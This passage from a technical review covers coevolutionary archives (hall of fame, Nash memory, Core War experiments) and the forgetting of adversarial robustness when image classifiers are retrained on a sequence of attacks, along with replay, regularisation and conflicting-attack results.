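3. Do the same for the attackers, using past champion defenders.
4. Copy the best individual on each side into that side's hall of fame, where it stays unchanged.
5. Repeat with the new generation.

In the number game, suppose the hall of fame contains P, Q and R, and R is the current opponent. P and a new player, (7, 11), both beat R, so if players are tested only against R, the search may well return to P. If they are tested against the whole hall of fame, P loses to Q while (7, 11) beats all three, so selection favors the player that makes real progress. That player must still arise by mutation, because the hall of fame cannot produce it.

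Rosin and Belew's other techniques protect variety within the current generation. In "competitive fitness sharing", each opponent is worth one point, split equally among the players that beat it. If 50 defenders stop an attack, each earns 1/50 of a point. If only one defender stops it, that defender earns the whole point, so a rare but useful defence has a good chance of surviving even in an otherwise mediocre defender. "Shared sampling" picks a strong and varied group of opponents, so that fewer contests are needed.

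With a hall of fame, the number of contests per generation grows with the length of the run. If 100 candidates play every past champion in every generation, they play about 100,000 contests in the thousandth generation and about 50 million over all 1,000 generations. If each candidate plays a random sample of ten past champions, the total falls to about a million, but by the end any particular old champion appears in only 1% of the samples. A weakness that only that champion exploits may therefore go undetected for many generations.

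Many of these contests also do little to distinguish the candidates, because late in a run nearly every candidate beats the champions of the early generations. The easy test sequences in Hillis's first experiment had the same problem. Experimenters cannot safely delete the old champions, though, because one that every candidate beats now may start winning again once the population changes. A good record against the archive also does not guarantee strength against other opponents. In one set of experiments, individuals evolved with a hall of fame made clearer progress against their own history but lost to individuals evolved without one.

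Rosin and Belew tried the idea on small games. ARLAS, a later method for training language models against an attacking model, borrows from their work.

### Keeping only the opponents that matter

In *A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution*, Ficici and Pollack describe a more selective archive, the "Nash memory", which weights old strategies by how much they still contribute. It stores a mixed strategy and a reserve of strategies that the mixture currently leaves out. When the evolutionary search finds a challenger that beats the mixture on average, the algorithm computes a Nash equilibrium among the challenger and all stored strategies. The strategies used in the equilibrium form the new mixture, and the others go into the reserve.

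Rock-paper-scissors shows why the reserve matters. Suppose the memory contains only rock. Paper beats it, and the equilibrium between rock and paper is to play paper every time, so rock moves to the reserve. Then scissors beats paper. Because rock is still in the reserve, the new equilibrium is to play all three with equal probability, and no later challenger can beat it. If the algorithm had deleted rock, the equilibrium would have been to play scissors every time, rock would have won next, and the cycle would have continued.

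Ficici and Pollack compare the mechanism to a ratchet, because the quality of the mixture moves towards that of an equilibrium strategy without slipping back. They tested both it and the hall of fame on Watson and Pollack's intransitive number game. The guarantee holds only if there is enough storage, as the example with rock suggests. The original method also required a symmetric game, in which both players choose from the same strategies. Attackers and defenders have different strategies to choose from. *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* (Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis, 2006) extended the method to games of this kind. In complex games, the reserve can become unwieldy, so Manning (2010) used a version of limited size in *Using Resource-Limited Nash Memory to Improve an Othello Evaluation Function*.

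Shi, Xie and Li (2025), in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, tried a less demanding substitute for a large archive. Part of each candidate's fitness comes from playing one long-lasting "marker" opponent, which the algorithm replaces only when candidates have met certain criteria, and the rest comes from playing the current population. They used KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, to measure how far the evolved mix of moves was from equilibrium. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, evolution with a marker ended at 0.0005, while evolution without one ended at 0.088, slightly farther from equilibrium than it had started.

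The benefit nearly vanished in a version with 1,000 moves, where the figures were 0.0114 without a marker and 0.0108 with one. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which builds a collection of strategies and trains each new one against a mixture of them, reached 0.0011 in that game. One fixed point of comparison may be enough when there are few strategies to forget, but the growing collection worked about ten times better when there were a thousand.

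### Digital Red Queen

The most detailed recent evidence on the length of memory comes from *Digital Red Queen*, in which Kumar and colleagues had a language model write programs for Core War. These programs, called warriors, share a circular block of 8,000 memory cells and try to crash each other. Instructions and data are not kept separate, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's code or its own. Warriors commonly scatter instructions that end any process that runs them, or copy themselves to many places. A warrior scores points for staying alive, and scores more when fewer others survive.

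Each run starts with one warrior written by a human. In every round, the language model repeatedly rewrites warriors to find one that does well against earlier champions, and the winner becomes the next champion. The search keeps the best warrior for each combination of number of processes started and amount of memory covered, so that unusual designs survive long enough to be improved. Without this rule, the search found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

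Kumar and colleagues varied K, the number of past champions that each new warrior had to face. With K = 1 it faced only the latest champion, and with K = 10 it faced all of them. They did 96 independent runs from different starting warriors and counted loops of three champions in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Increasing K from 1 to 10 reduced the number of loops by 77%.

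Such a loop always includes a later champion that loses to an earlier one, but it does not prove that old strategies came back in turn. If the three warriors come from successive rounds and each beat its predecessor, the loop is regression in the strict sense, because the newest warrior loses to an opponent that the previous champion could beat. Loops still occurred at K = 10, possibly because new warriors faced their predecessors all at once in a shared battle, whereas Kumar and colleagues counted loops from one-on-one battles. A warrior can do well in a shared battle without being able to beat each opponent individually.

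The comparison also tests only the effect of changing the opponents. For every K, each round's search started with material that included all previous champions. Even the K = 1 runs therefore had a kind of memory, which could have helped the search preserve an old strength or bring back an old strategy unchanged.

The warriors also improved against opponents they had not trained against. Kumar and colleagues tested them against 317 human-written warriors and called the share that a warrior beat or tied its "generality". In a preliminary experiment, after a single round of training against one opponent, the average warrior beat or tied 27.9% of the human-written warriors in that test. Over many rounds, average generality rose for every value of K, including K = 1, where loops were most common. A line of programs can thus improve against new opponents while losing to some of its old ones.

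Kumar and colleagues also described each warrior's behaviour by its scores against all the human warriors. Across separate runs, these profiles became more alike as the rounds went by, although the source code did not. Within a run, the profile also changed less with each round. This slowdown is partly expected when warriors face the full history of opponents, since adding one more to a long list makes little difference. The similarity between runs is harder to explain that way, and Kumar and colleagues take it as a sign that the runs are approaching one general-purpose way of fighting.

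The effect is weak. It appears only in averages over many runs, and the fitted curve implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. If the effect holds, it suggests that contests in Core War don't have to cycle forever, at least when each new program faces a long enough history of earlier programs.

Another way to broaden the opposition is to keep many different opponents from the same period. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that evolves the two sides in turn. Each side evolves against a fixed and varied set of solutions from the other, so what it must learn does not depend on a single champion.

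### From evolving programs to neural networks

These experiments are good evidence that cycling arises easily and that remembering old opponents reduces it. They are much weaker evidence of how badly a large neural network will forget. In *Digital Red Queen*, the language model only edited programs and was not trained on the results. Each champion was a program of at most 100 instructions, which the experimenters could store and reuse exactly. In adversarial training, a network has one set of weights, and each round changes the weights that its earlier defences depend on.

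A population can hold one defence in some members and a different defence in others, and a Nash memory can keep both indefinitely by mixing them. A developer who deploys one network needs all the defences in that network at the same time. Training against old attackers favours retaining the earlier defences, but whether one network can hold them all depends on its capacity and on conflicts between the attacks. The number game doesn't test these limits, because a player there can always improve by raising both numbers.

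The games also don't show how often attacks on neural networks form loops, because Watson and Pollack built a loop into their rules, and Core War has well-known tactics that beat one another in a circle.

There is some evidence that the archives themselves work with neural networks. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* applies the asymmetric version of Nash memory to generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator and a detector train against each other and can go in circles. The resulting mixtures of networks were harder to exploit than networks from ordinary training, and less prone to mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image. As with mixed defences in game theory, the benefit comes from the whole mixture, not from any single network in it.

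## Image classifiers retrained on one attack after another

Image classifiers offer the most direct test of whether a network can keep its old defences while learning new ones. A researcher trains a network on one attack, fine-tunes it (continues its training) on a second, and then tests it against the first again.

An attack in these experiments combines a set of allowed changes to the image with a method of searching that set. The main sets are:

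- **ℓ∞:** every pixel may change, but no colour value by more than a fixed budget, usually 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 3%.
- **ℓ2:** the square root of the sum of all squared changes stays below a limit, so the attack can change many pixels slightly or a few pixels more.
- **ℓ1:** the plain sum of the changes stays below a limit, which favours large changes to a few pixels.
- **StAdv:** parts of the picture shift by tiny distances.
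- **ReColor:** colours change by one rule across the whole picture.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) can both search the same ℓ∞ set, but FGSM takes one step and PGD takes many, so PGD usually does more damage.

### Two attacks in turn

Zhou and Hua built sequences of two or three tasks from unaltered images and images altered by the FGSM and PGD attacks. They trained networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10, and the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They plotted how the first defence weakened, but their tables give only the accuracies at the end of each sequence, so the best benchmark in the tables is joint training on both attacks.

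| Dataset | PGD accuracy: PGD first, then FGSM | PGD accuracy: joint training | FGSM accuracy: FGSM first, then PGD | FGSM accuracy: joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.56% | 94.29% | 96.48% | 96.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 17.14% | 42.56% | 34.90% | 49.81% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.89% | 21.45% | 24.08% | 35.27% |

Zhou and Hua conclude that networks seem to forget more when a hard attack comes before an easy one. The first two datasets fit that conclusion. On CIFAR-10, the network fell 25 points short of joint training when PGD came first and 15 points short when FGSM came first. On CIFAR-100, the pattern reversed, with a shortfall of about half a point when PGD came first and 11 points when FGSM came first. The CIFAR-10 figure of 34.90% is doubtful because the same number appears in the table for a different sequence, FGSM followed by unaltered images.

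Zhou and Hua suggest that an easy attack takes so little learning that the network overfits to it. They also plotted the network's internal features and found that FGSM and PGD versions of the same class formed separate clusters. They think that forming the new cluster breaks up the old one.

Some of the collapse on MNIST may be due to a known weakness of one-step training rather than to forgetting. Networks trained on FGSM alone can resist FGSM well and still have almost no resistance to PGD, because the training can distort the gradient that FGSM's single step follows.

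A test with PGD at two budgets avoids the problem because both attacks take many steps. On CIFAR-10, training on the strong version and then the weak one left 10.89% accuracy under the strong version, compared with 36.57% for joint training. Training in the opposite order left 36.59% accuracy under the weak version, close to the 37.03% from joint training. These results support the order effect, although the paper gives the budgets as 8/255 for the strong attack and 80/255 for the weak one, which must be a mistake.

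A network can lose robustness to an attack without being retrained on another. When Zhou and Hua trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD adversarial examples and then on unaltered images, its accuracy under PGD was 15.19%, compared with 44.86% for a network trained on both together. *MemLoss* (2025) describes forgetting within a single run of adversarial training. In a toy problem with two classes of points on a plane, the boundary learned in one pass through the data fitted that pass's adversarial examples but misclassified some from the previous pass.

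### Replay without the old examples

Zhou and Hua's remedy, Anisotropic and Isotropic Replay (AIR), stores no examples of earlier attacks. It keeps a frozen copy of the network from before the new training and uses that copy as a teacher:

1. Build adversarial examples with the new attack and train the network to classify them, as in ordinary adversarial training.
2. Add random noise to the same examples, then rotate, crop, flip or partly erase them. This breaks up the new attack's particular pattern. Train the network to give the same output probabilities as the teacher on these altered copies. This is the "isotropic" part.
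3. Blend pairs of the new adversarial examples, with between 30% and 70% of each image in the blend. Again train the network to match the teacher's outputs. This is the "anisotropic" part, which covers the space between classes.
4. Penalise differences between the network's own outputs on a new adversarial example and on its noisy copy, so that both end up in the same cluster.

The training loss adds these parts together:

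$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AIR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}} + \lambda_{\text{SD}}\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{IR}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}}) + \lambda_{\text{Reg}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Reg}}$$

The first term covers step 1, the two in brackets cover steps 2 and 3, and the last covers step 4. The two λs set how much weight the old behaviour gets.

The method relies on every adversarial version of an image lying close to the original. If the new network matches the old one everywhere near the original, the two should also match on examples from old attacks, even though the new network never sees them. Researchers call this pseudo-replay.

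On CIFAR-10, with PGD first and FGSM second, AIR raised accuracy under PGD from 17.14% to 43.00% but lowered accuracy under FGSM, the new attack, from 60.24% to 52.26%. When the second task was unaltered images, AIR raised PGD accuracy from 15.19% to 41.21% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 83.59% to 77.02%. On MNIST, it restored accuracy under PGD to 96.25% without lowering accuracy under FGSM. On CIFAR-100, where training in this order caused less forgetting, AIR raised accuracy under the old attack by 2.5 points and lowered it under the new one by 3.

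When AIR trains on PGD first and FGSM second, its CIFAR-10 results are slightly better than joint training's. Zhou and Hua suggest that earlier attacks may help prepare a model for later ones. When unaltered images came second, AIR's accuracy under PGD stayed below the 44.86% from joint training. Zhou and Hua also report that AIR's performance can fluctuate, and they suggest monitoring training to pick a good version, so a half-point lead under PGD means little.

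A simpler baseline that reuses the earlier network's features kept PGD accuracy at 42.51%, almost as high as AIR's, but reached only 44.54% under FGSM. When training moved from unaltered images to PGD, the baseline's accuracy under PGD was 30.90%, compared with 45.14% for AIR. Protecting an old defence is easy if the network hardly changes, so accuracy under the new attack matters as much as accuracy under the old one.

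Pseudo-replay is more useful when the developer no longer has the old attacks. Zhou and Hua argue that privacy rules or legal limits may prevent access to the old data. Dai and colleagues point out that a defender does not forget how an attack works and can always use it again. This is true of published attack algorithms, as long as the developer still has training images. Zhou and Hua's assumption fits better when the developer only ever had captured examples from an unknown attacker and could not keep them.

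### Four attacks in sequence

Dai and colleagues aim to meet the separate requirements for old and new attacks described earlier, a goal they call "continual adaptive robustness". They take the worst loss that any known attack causes on each image and average it over all images. This average must normally stay below a limit, δ_known, but for a grace period Δt after a new attack appears, it only has to stay below a higher limit, δ_unknown.

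Retraining from scratch on every known attack is slow, so it requires a large Δt. A general-purpose defence that is never updated takes no time, but would need a loose δ_known. Fine-tuning is a compromise between the two, provided it doesn't destroy the earlier defences.

Dai and colleagues tested this in the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier. They trained the network on ℓ2 attacks for 100 passes through the data, then on StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColor in turn for ten passes each, using only the newest attack at each stage. After every stage they measured accuracy under all four attacks. The resulting cross-play table shows accuracy, so a fall along a row means that row's attack has become more effective.

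| Accuracy (%) under | After ℓ2 | Then StAdv | Then ℓ∞ | Then ReColor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 69.70 | 45.45 | 70.53 | 66.47 |
| StAdv | 2.08 | 54.50 | 11.17 | 3.93 |
| ℓ∞ | 28.41 | 6.09 | 41.63 | 29.60 |
| ReColor | 44.94 | 41.98 | 63.46 | 69.03 |
| No attack | 91.17 | 80.89 | 87.99 | 90.41 |

The second column describes the network just after StAdv training. Its accuracy under StAdv is 54.50%, but its accuracy under ℓ2, the attack it first trained on, has fallen by 24 points. It also misclassifies ten more of every hundred unaltered images. Its average accuracy over the two known attacks is 49.98%, and its union accuracy is 41.05%. These figures imply that the network classifies about 41 of every 100 images correctly under both attacks, 4 only under ℓ2, 13 only under StAdv, and about 41 under neither.

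In the same column, accuracy under ℓ∞ fell from 28.41% to 6.09%. This does not count as regression because the network had never trained on ℓ∞. Its partial resistance was a by-product of ℓ2 training, and a developer who tested only known attacks would not have noticed the drop.

A classifier can also regain a lost defence without replay. Training on ℓ∞ attacks raised accuracy under ℓ2 attacks from 45.45% to 70.53%, slightly above its original level, presumably because the two attacks change images in similar ways. Accuracy under StAdv, which changes images very differently, fell sharply in the same stage.

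Fine-tuning on StAdv for 25 passes instead of ten changed little. Accuracy under ℓ2 was 44.17%, so most of the loss came in the first ten. Dai and colleagues also ran a different sequence, ℓ∞ followed by StAdv and then ReColor. Accuracy under ℓ∞ fell from 51.49% to 31.14% after StAdv and to 25.27% after ReColor. Methods that kept all known attacks in training held it at 40% or more after the second attack and 35% or more after the third.

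### Linking the attacks through the network's outputs

Why should training on one attack protect against another at all? Dai and colleagues answer with a theorem about the network's logits, the scores it gives each class before turning them into probabilities. Let h(x) be the logits for image x, and let C₁(x) and C₂(x) be the altered versions of x that attacks 1 and 2 allow. L₁ and L₂ are the average losses under the two attacks, with L₁ the larger. For n randomly drawn images, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

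$$\mathcal{L}_1(h)-\mathcal{L}_2(h)\le \frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{x'\in C_1(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2+\max_{x'\in C_2(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2\Big)+D .$$

Each maximum is the farthest an attack can move one image's logits. If neither attack can move them far, the network must do about equally well under both.

The proof has three steps. It assumes that the loss changes at most M₁ times as fast as the logits, so the difference in loss between two attacked versions of an image is at most M₁ times the distance between their logits. By the triangle inequality, that distance is no greater than the sum of their distances from the logits of the unaltered image. Finally, the average over n images may differ from the true average, and D allows for this:

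$$D = M_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}},$$

where M₂ is the largest possible loss. With M₂ = 1, 10,000 images and 95% confidence, D is about 0.014. If M₁ is also 1 and the two attacks move the logits by at most 0.1 and 0.3 on average, the losses can differ by at most 0.414.

The bound suggests adding a penalty to the training loss, which Dai and colleagues call adversarial ℓ2 regularisation:

$$R(h)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{x'\in C(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2 .$$

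Here m is the number of training images, and "ℓ2" refers to the distance between logits, whichever attack is in use. For each image, the training program searches for the allowed change that moves the logits farthest, and penalises that distance. The search uses only one gradient step to save time. λ controls the strength of the penalty.

The theorem does not by itself guarantee that a network will stay robust to an old attack after fine-tuning on a new one, because it compares two attacks on one fixed network and fine-tuning changes the network. A network that gives every image the same logits satisfies the bound perfectly but cannot tell images apart. If the network is fine-tuned on only the newest attack, the penalty covers only that attack, so nothing directly limits the old attack's term in the bound.

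Dai and colleagues used ℓ2 and StAdv attacks to test a companion result, which places the same bound on the gap between the loss under the worse of the two attacks and the loss on unaltered images. This gap rose and fell with the logit distances. Both grew during fine-tuning even with regularisation, though they were smaller than without it. The loss on unaltered images fell in either case, but the loss under attack fell only with regularisation and rose without it.

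### How much the penalty helped

With the penalty in both initial training and fine-tuning, training on StAdv attacks lowered accuracy under ℓ2 attacks from 69.84% to 62.22%, a loss of about 8 points instead of 24. After the next stage, which trained on ℓ∞ attacks, accuracy under StAdv was 47.33%, compared with 11.17% without the penalty.

The StAdv figure is weaker evidence of memory. The regularised network already had 48.23% accuracy under StAdv before it had trained on that attack. StAdv training raised this to 61.50%, and ℓ∞ training then removed the whole gain. Here the penalty gave the network a much higher starting accuracy but did not help it retain what it learned from StAdv training.

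Replay protected that gain better. Dai and colleagues adapted a rule from *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021). For each batch of images, the rule picks just one known attack, with a probability proportional to the network's recent error under that attack. If the errors under three attacks are 30%, 50% and 60%, it picks them 21%, 36% and 43% of the time, so the network trains most on the attacks that cause the most errors. With both replay and the penalty, accuracy under StAdv fell from 65.14% to 61.55% and then 58.50% as later attacks were introduced.

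The next table gives union accuracy over the attacks known at each stage, along with the total time for the three rounds of fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning method | After StAdv | After ℓ∞ | After ReColor | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 41.05% | 7.95% | 2.49% | 7.5 |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 55.04% | 36.66% | 19.20% | 10.7 |
| Replay by error rate | 48.13% | 28.96% | 29.44% | 7.0 |
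| Replay by error rate, with penalty | 55.83% | 35.68% | 34.92% | 9.7 |
| Worst known attack for each image | 51.32% | 35.18% | 36.02% | 18.1 |

By the last stage, replay without the penalty was 10 points better than the penalty without replay, and combining them was 5.48 points better than replay alone. Training on the worst attack for each image, with no penalty, did slightly better than the combination. The two methods took almost the same total time, about 27 hours, because the penalty lengthened the initial training from 8.7 to 17.2 hours. The combination had higher accuracy on unaltered images, 87.62% against 83.64%.

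In summarizing their findings, Dai and colleagues report that the penalty improved union accuracy by up to 7.85 points in fine-tuning. This figure comes from a separate experiment on ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. For each of 144 pairs of a first and a second attack, they started from a network trained without the penalty and fine-tuned it with replay. The 7.85-point gain was for ℓ2 followed by an attack that adds artificial snow. Another pair, StAdv followed by an attack that overlays coloured shapes, had a larger gain of 8.66 points.

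Union accuracy rose for most of the 144 pairs, but accuracy under the first attack rose for some and fell for others. It generally fell when the second attack was ℓ∞. A higher union accuracy therefore doesn't always mean the network forgot less. Accuracy on unaltered images also tended to fall.

In the long sequences, the penalty helped much less on ImageNette than on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 it generally gave no improvement over unregularised fine-tuning. Training from scratch on all attacks beat the regularised sequence on both ImageNette and CIFAR-100.

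### Random noise as a cheaper penalty

Searching for the change that moves the logits farthest takes time, so Dai and colleagues tried measuring the logit distance after adding uniform or Gaussian noise instead.

In initial training, noise worked about as well as the adversarial version of the penalty against unfamiliar attacks. CIFAR-10 networks trained on ℓ2 were tested against 12 attacks. Their average accuracy was 44.25% without a penalty, 48.92% with the adversarial version, 49.16% with uniform noise and 49.33% with Gaussian noise. But noise weakened the defence against the attack used in training. In networks trained on ℓ∞, accuracy under ℓ∞ was 50.98% without a penalty, 51.47% with the adversarial version and 40.59% with uniform noise.

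In fine-tuning, uniform noise lowered union accuracy for many of the 144 pairs, and Gaussian noise generally hurt too. Robustness to random changes seems to help prepare a network for unknown attacks but to interfere with the defences it is learning or has already learned.

### Other ways to keep old defences

Croce and Hein used replay to fine-tune a CIFAR-10 network that had been trained on ℓ∞ attacks. After three passes on a mixture of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, its accuracy under ℓ1 rose from 7.7% to 48.7%, while its accuracy under ℓ∞ fell only from 48.1% to 44.3%. Their largest network lost more accuracy under ℓ∞, 11 points, while its union accuracy rose from 8.1% to 51.2%.

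Some later methods choose more carefully what to store. In *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024) keep a buffer of 1,000 images. They rank candidate images by how consistently the network classifies several altered copies of each, then pick images at regular intervals along the ranking so that the buffer holds both typical and borderline cases. A second component trains the network to match its predecessor's outputs on the stored images.

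On CIFAR-10 this method, SSEAT, improved accuracy under five attacks by 3 to 7 points over plain sequential training. Accuracy rose most on unaltered images, from 60.52% to 81.92%. Plain sequential training had already kept 68% to 73% accuracy under all five attacks, so the method had little forgetting to repair. All five were ℓ∞ attacks with the same limit on how much each pixel could change, and the attackers had no access to the network's internals.

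Other defences store summaries of images instead of the images themselves. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) keeps one average feature vector for each class under each attack and mixes these vectors into later training. The defence gets only ten examples per class of each new attack. In a sequence of nine attacks on CIFAR-10, a network trained without the stored vectors ended with error rates above 50% under PGD and another early attack. With the vectors, average accuracy over all attacks met so far still fell from 94.5% to 78.2%. A version with unlimited data and a separate defence model for every attack stayed at about 95%, so the decline is due more to limited examples and storage than to the nine attacks being impossible to handle together.

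*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) also uses separate components. Its method, DDeR, adds small trainable modules to a large frozen image model and gives each attack its own router, which determines how the modules are combined. Old routers stay in place when a new one is added. Nobody labels the attack on an incoming image, so another network has to predict which router to use.

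On ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, DDeR had 67% to 70% accuracy under each of five attacks, compared with 57% to 59% for SSEAT. These figures are surprisingly high. DDeR's accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8/255 was 67.38%, only 3 points below its accuracy on unaltered images. The best ℓ∞ result among the networks that Croce and Hein tested on ImageNet was 41.7%, at half that budget. One likely reason for DDeR's high figures is that the attacks did not target the complete defence, including the network that picks the router. Against attacks with different norms, DDeR's reported union accuracy was only 1.3 points higher than SSEAT's.

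Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, return to very small samples and replay artificial features drawn from a statistical model of each past attack. After ten attacks on ImageNet, their network had 25% to 28% accuracy under each, compared with 20% to 23% for SSEAT. It also led SSEAT by more than 4 points under every attack when they reordered a five-attack sequence. These results need independent confirmation because one table in the paper gives the new method the same figures that were published for DDeR, but in reverse order, so that stronger attacks appear to do less damage.

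Most of these newer tests provide little evidence about an attacker who studies the updated defence. In *Continual Adversarial Defense*, for example, attackers know the original classifier's design but don't know about the defence around it. As with stored examples, the high error rates without protection are still good evidence of forgetting, but high accuracy with protection is weaker evidence that the classifier is safe.

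### Why these experiments do not show cycling

In all the sequential experiments, the researchers choose the order of attacks in advance and tell the defender when a new one begins. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a real defender would need a monitoring system to detect an unknown attack and produce examples of it for training. Fine-tuning cannot start until those examples exist, so measured training times understate how long a system would remain exposed.

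The fixed order also means that no attacker reacts to the defender's latest training. The figures in the CIFAR-10 table suggest what might happen if one did. An attacker who always chose the most damaging of the four attacks would have followed the same order at first, using StAdv after ℓ2 training and ℓ∞ after StAdv training. After ℓ∞ training, that attacker would have returned to StAdv, under which accuracy was 11.17%. The experiment instead moved on to ReColor, under which accuracy was already 63.46%.

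If the defender had then trained only on StAdv again, the defence against ℓ∞ might have collapsed as before, and the two sides could have kept alternating. Nobody ran that round, and a network that has already trained on both attacks might retain more of its defence the second time, so the earlier rounds are not enough to predict whether the cycle would continue.

With replay and the penalty, ℓ∞ was the most damaging attack after each of the three rounds of fine-tuning, so an attacker limited to these four attacks would have had no reason to switch. The defender would have escaped the cycle, but the model's accuracy under ℓ∞, an attack it had been trained on, still ended at 36.39%.

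## Other causes of lost robustness: conflicting attacks and collapse during training

Replay can restore an old defence only if one network can hold all the defences at once and the training examples are strong enough to test them. Two attacks may conflict, so that no network resists both. If the training attack is weak, a network can learn to disable that attack instead of resisting it, and may then lose its robustness to stronger attacks within a single training run.

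### A task in which no classifier resists both attacks

Tramèr and Boneh used an artificial task with one strong feature and many weak ones to prove that attacks can be mutually exclusive. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1, with equal probability. The strong feature equals y with some fixed probability and −y otherwise. Each weak feature has a mean of ηy, where η is small, and a standard deviation of 1. One weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sum of many predicts it well.

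Suppose the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, and there are 10,000 weak features with η = 0.02. For inputs labelled +1, the sum of the weak features averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 2η, here 0.04, can lower every weak feature's average from 0.02 to −0.02 and the sum's average to −200, but it cannot change the strong feature from 1 to −1. An ℓ1 attack with a total budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature, but it can change the sum by at most 2.

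| Classifier relies on | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

A cleverer combination of the features does not help. When the ℓ∞ attack reverses the weak features of an input labelled +1, the result has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. When the ℓ1 attack reverses the strong feature of an input labelled −1, the result has exactly the same distribution. Let p be the probability that a classifier answers +1 on inputs of this kind, and q the probability that it answers +1 on their mirror image, with a strong feature typical of −1 and weak features typical of +1. Its accuracies under the two attacks are then

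$$A_\infty = \tfrac12(1+p-q), \qquad A_1 = \tfrac12(1+q-p), \qquad A_\infty + A_1 = 1 .$$

Whatever a classifier gains under one attack it loses under the other. More damaging attacks within the same budgets can only lower the total.

The proof covers every classifier, regardless of training method, so replaying old ℓ∞ examples during ℓ1 training cannot remove the conflict. It would only give the learner indistinguishable inputs with opposite labels. More data and a larger network would not help either.

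Whether the attacks conflict depends on their budgets. Tramèr and Boneh also describe settings of the same task in which one classifier can resist both attacks, but only if it is non-linear. A developer who tried only linear classifiers in those settings would wrongly conclude that the attacks conflict.

### How much attacks on images conflict

Tramèr and Boneh looked for conflict between attacks in real images by training networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 2000/255 in the ℓ1 norm. One joint training method used both adversarial versions of each image, and the other used only the more damaging version.

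| Accuracy (%) after training on | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both versions | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| More damaging version | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

A network that matched both specialists (the networks trained on a single attack) could reach a union accuracy of 66.2%. The better joint network fell 5 points short of that. But its accuracies under the two attacks add up to 128%, whereas in the artificial task the sum cannot exceed 100%, so the attacks seem to interfere with each other only slightly at these budgets.

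The joint network also tended to fail on the same images under both attacks. Going by its figures, it classified about 61 of every 100 images correctly under both attacks, 5 only under the ℓ∞ attack, 1 only under the ℓ1 attack and 33 under neither.

Both joint networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so the shortfall appeared only on new images. There may have been too little training data. Tramèr and Boneh suggest, less hopefully, that the networks memorised the training images because they found no features that resist both attacks.

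On handwritten digits the shortfall was much larger. Specialists had 91.1% accuracy under ℓ∞, 78.5% under ℓ1 and 71.8% under ℓ2, but the best joint network had a union accuracy of only 52.4%. Part of this gap comes from gradient masking, in which an attack fails because the network's gradients are misleading, even though adversarial examples exist. The ℓ∞ specialist had learned to ignore pixel values below about 0.3. Most pixels in these images are background with a value of 0, so slightly changing one doesn't affect the loss, and the attack has no gradient to follow. This network had 78.1% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack that uses gradients, but only 14.0% under one that does not. The joint networks also learned to ignore small pixel values, which made them seem more resistant to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks during training than they were.

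### Better joint training

Some of the apparent conflict between attacks may come from a poor search for the worst perturbation. Worst-case training, often called MAX, runs a separate search for each attack and keeps the most damaging result. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) merges these searches with a method called multi steepest descent (MSD), which tries one step of each attack type, keeps the step that raises the loss most, and continues from there. Union accuracy under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks was 47.0% on CIFAR-10, versus 40.6% for simpler joint methods, and 58.4% on handwritten digits, versus 42.1%.

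The advantage on CIFAR-10 did not hold up in a later comparison. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) compared their method with results that Croce and Hein had obtained for five others on the same type of small network. All figures are averages over five runs under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks.

| Method and examples used in training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
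| AVG: all three attacks | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 |
| SAT: one of the three at random | 83.9 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 40.4 |
| E-AT: ℓ∞ or ℓ1 at random | 82.2 | 42.7 | 67.5 | 53.6 | 42.4 |
| MSD: merged search | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 |
| MAX: most damaging of the three | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
| RAMP | 81.2 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 44.6 |

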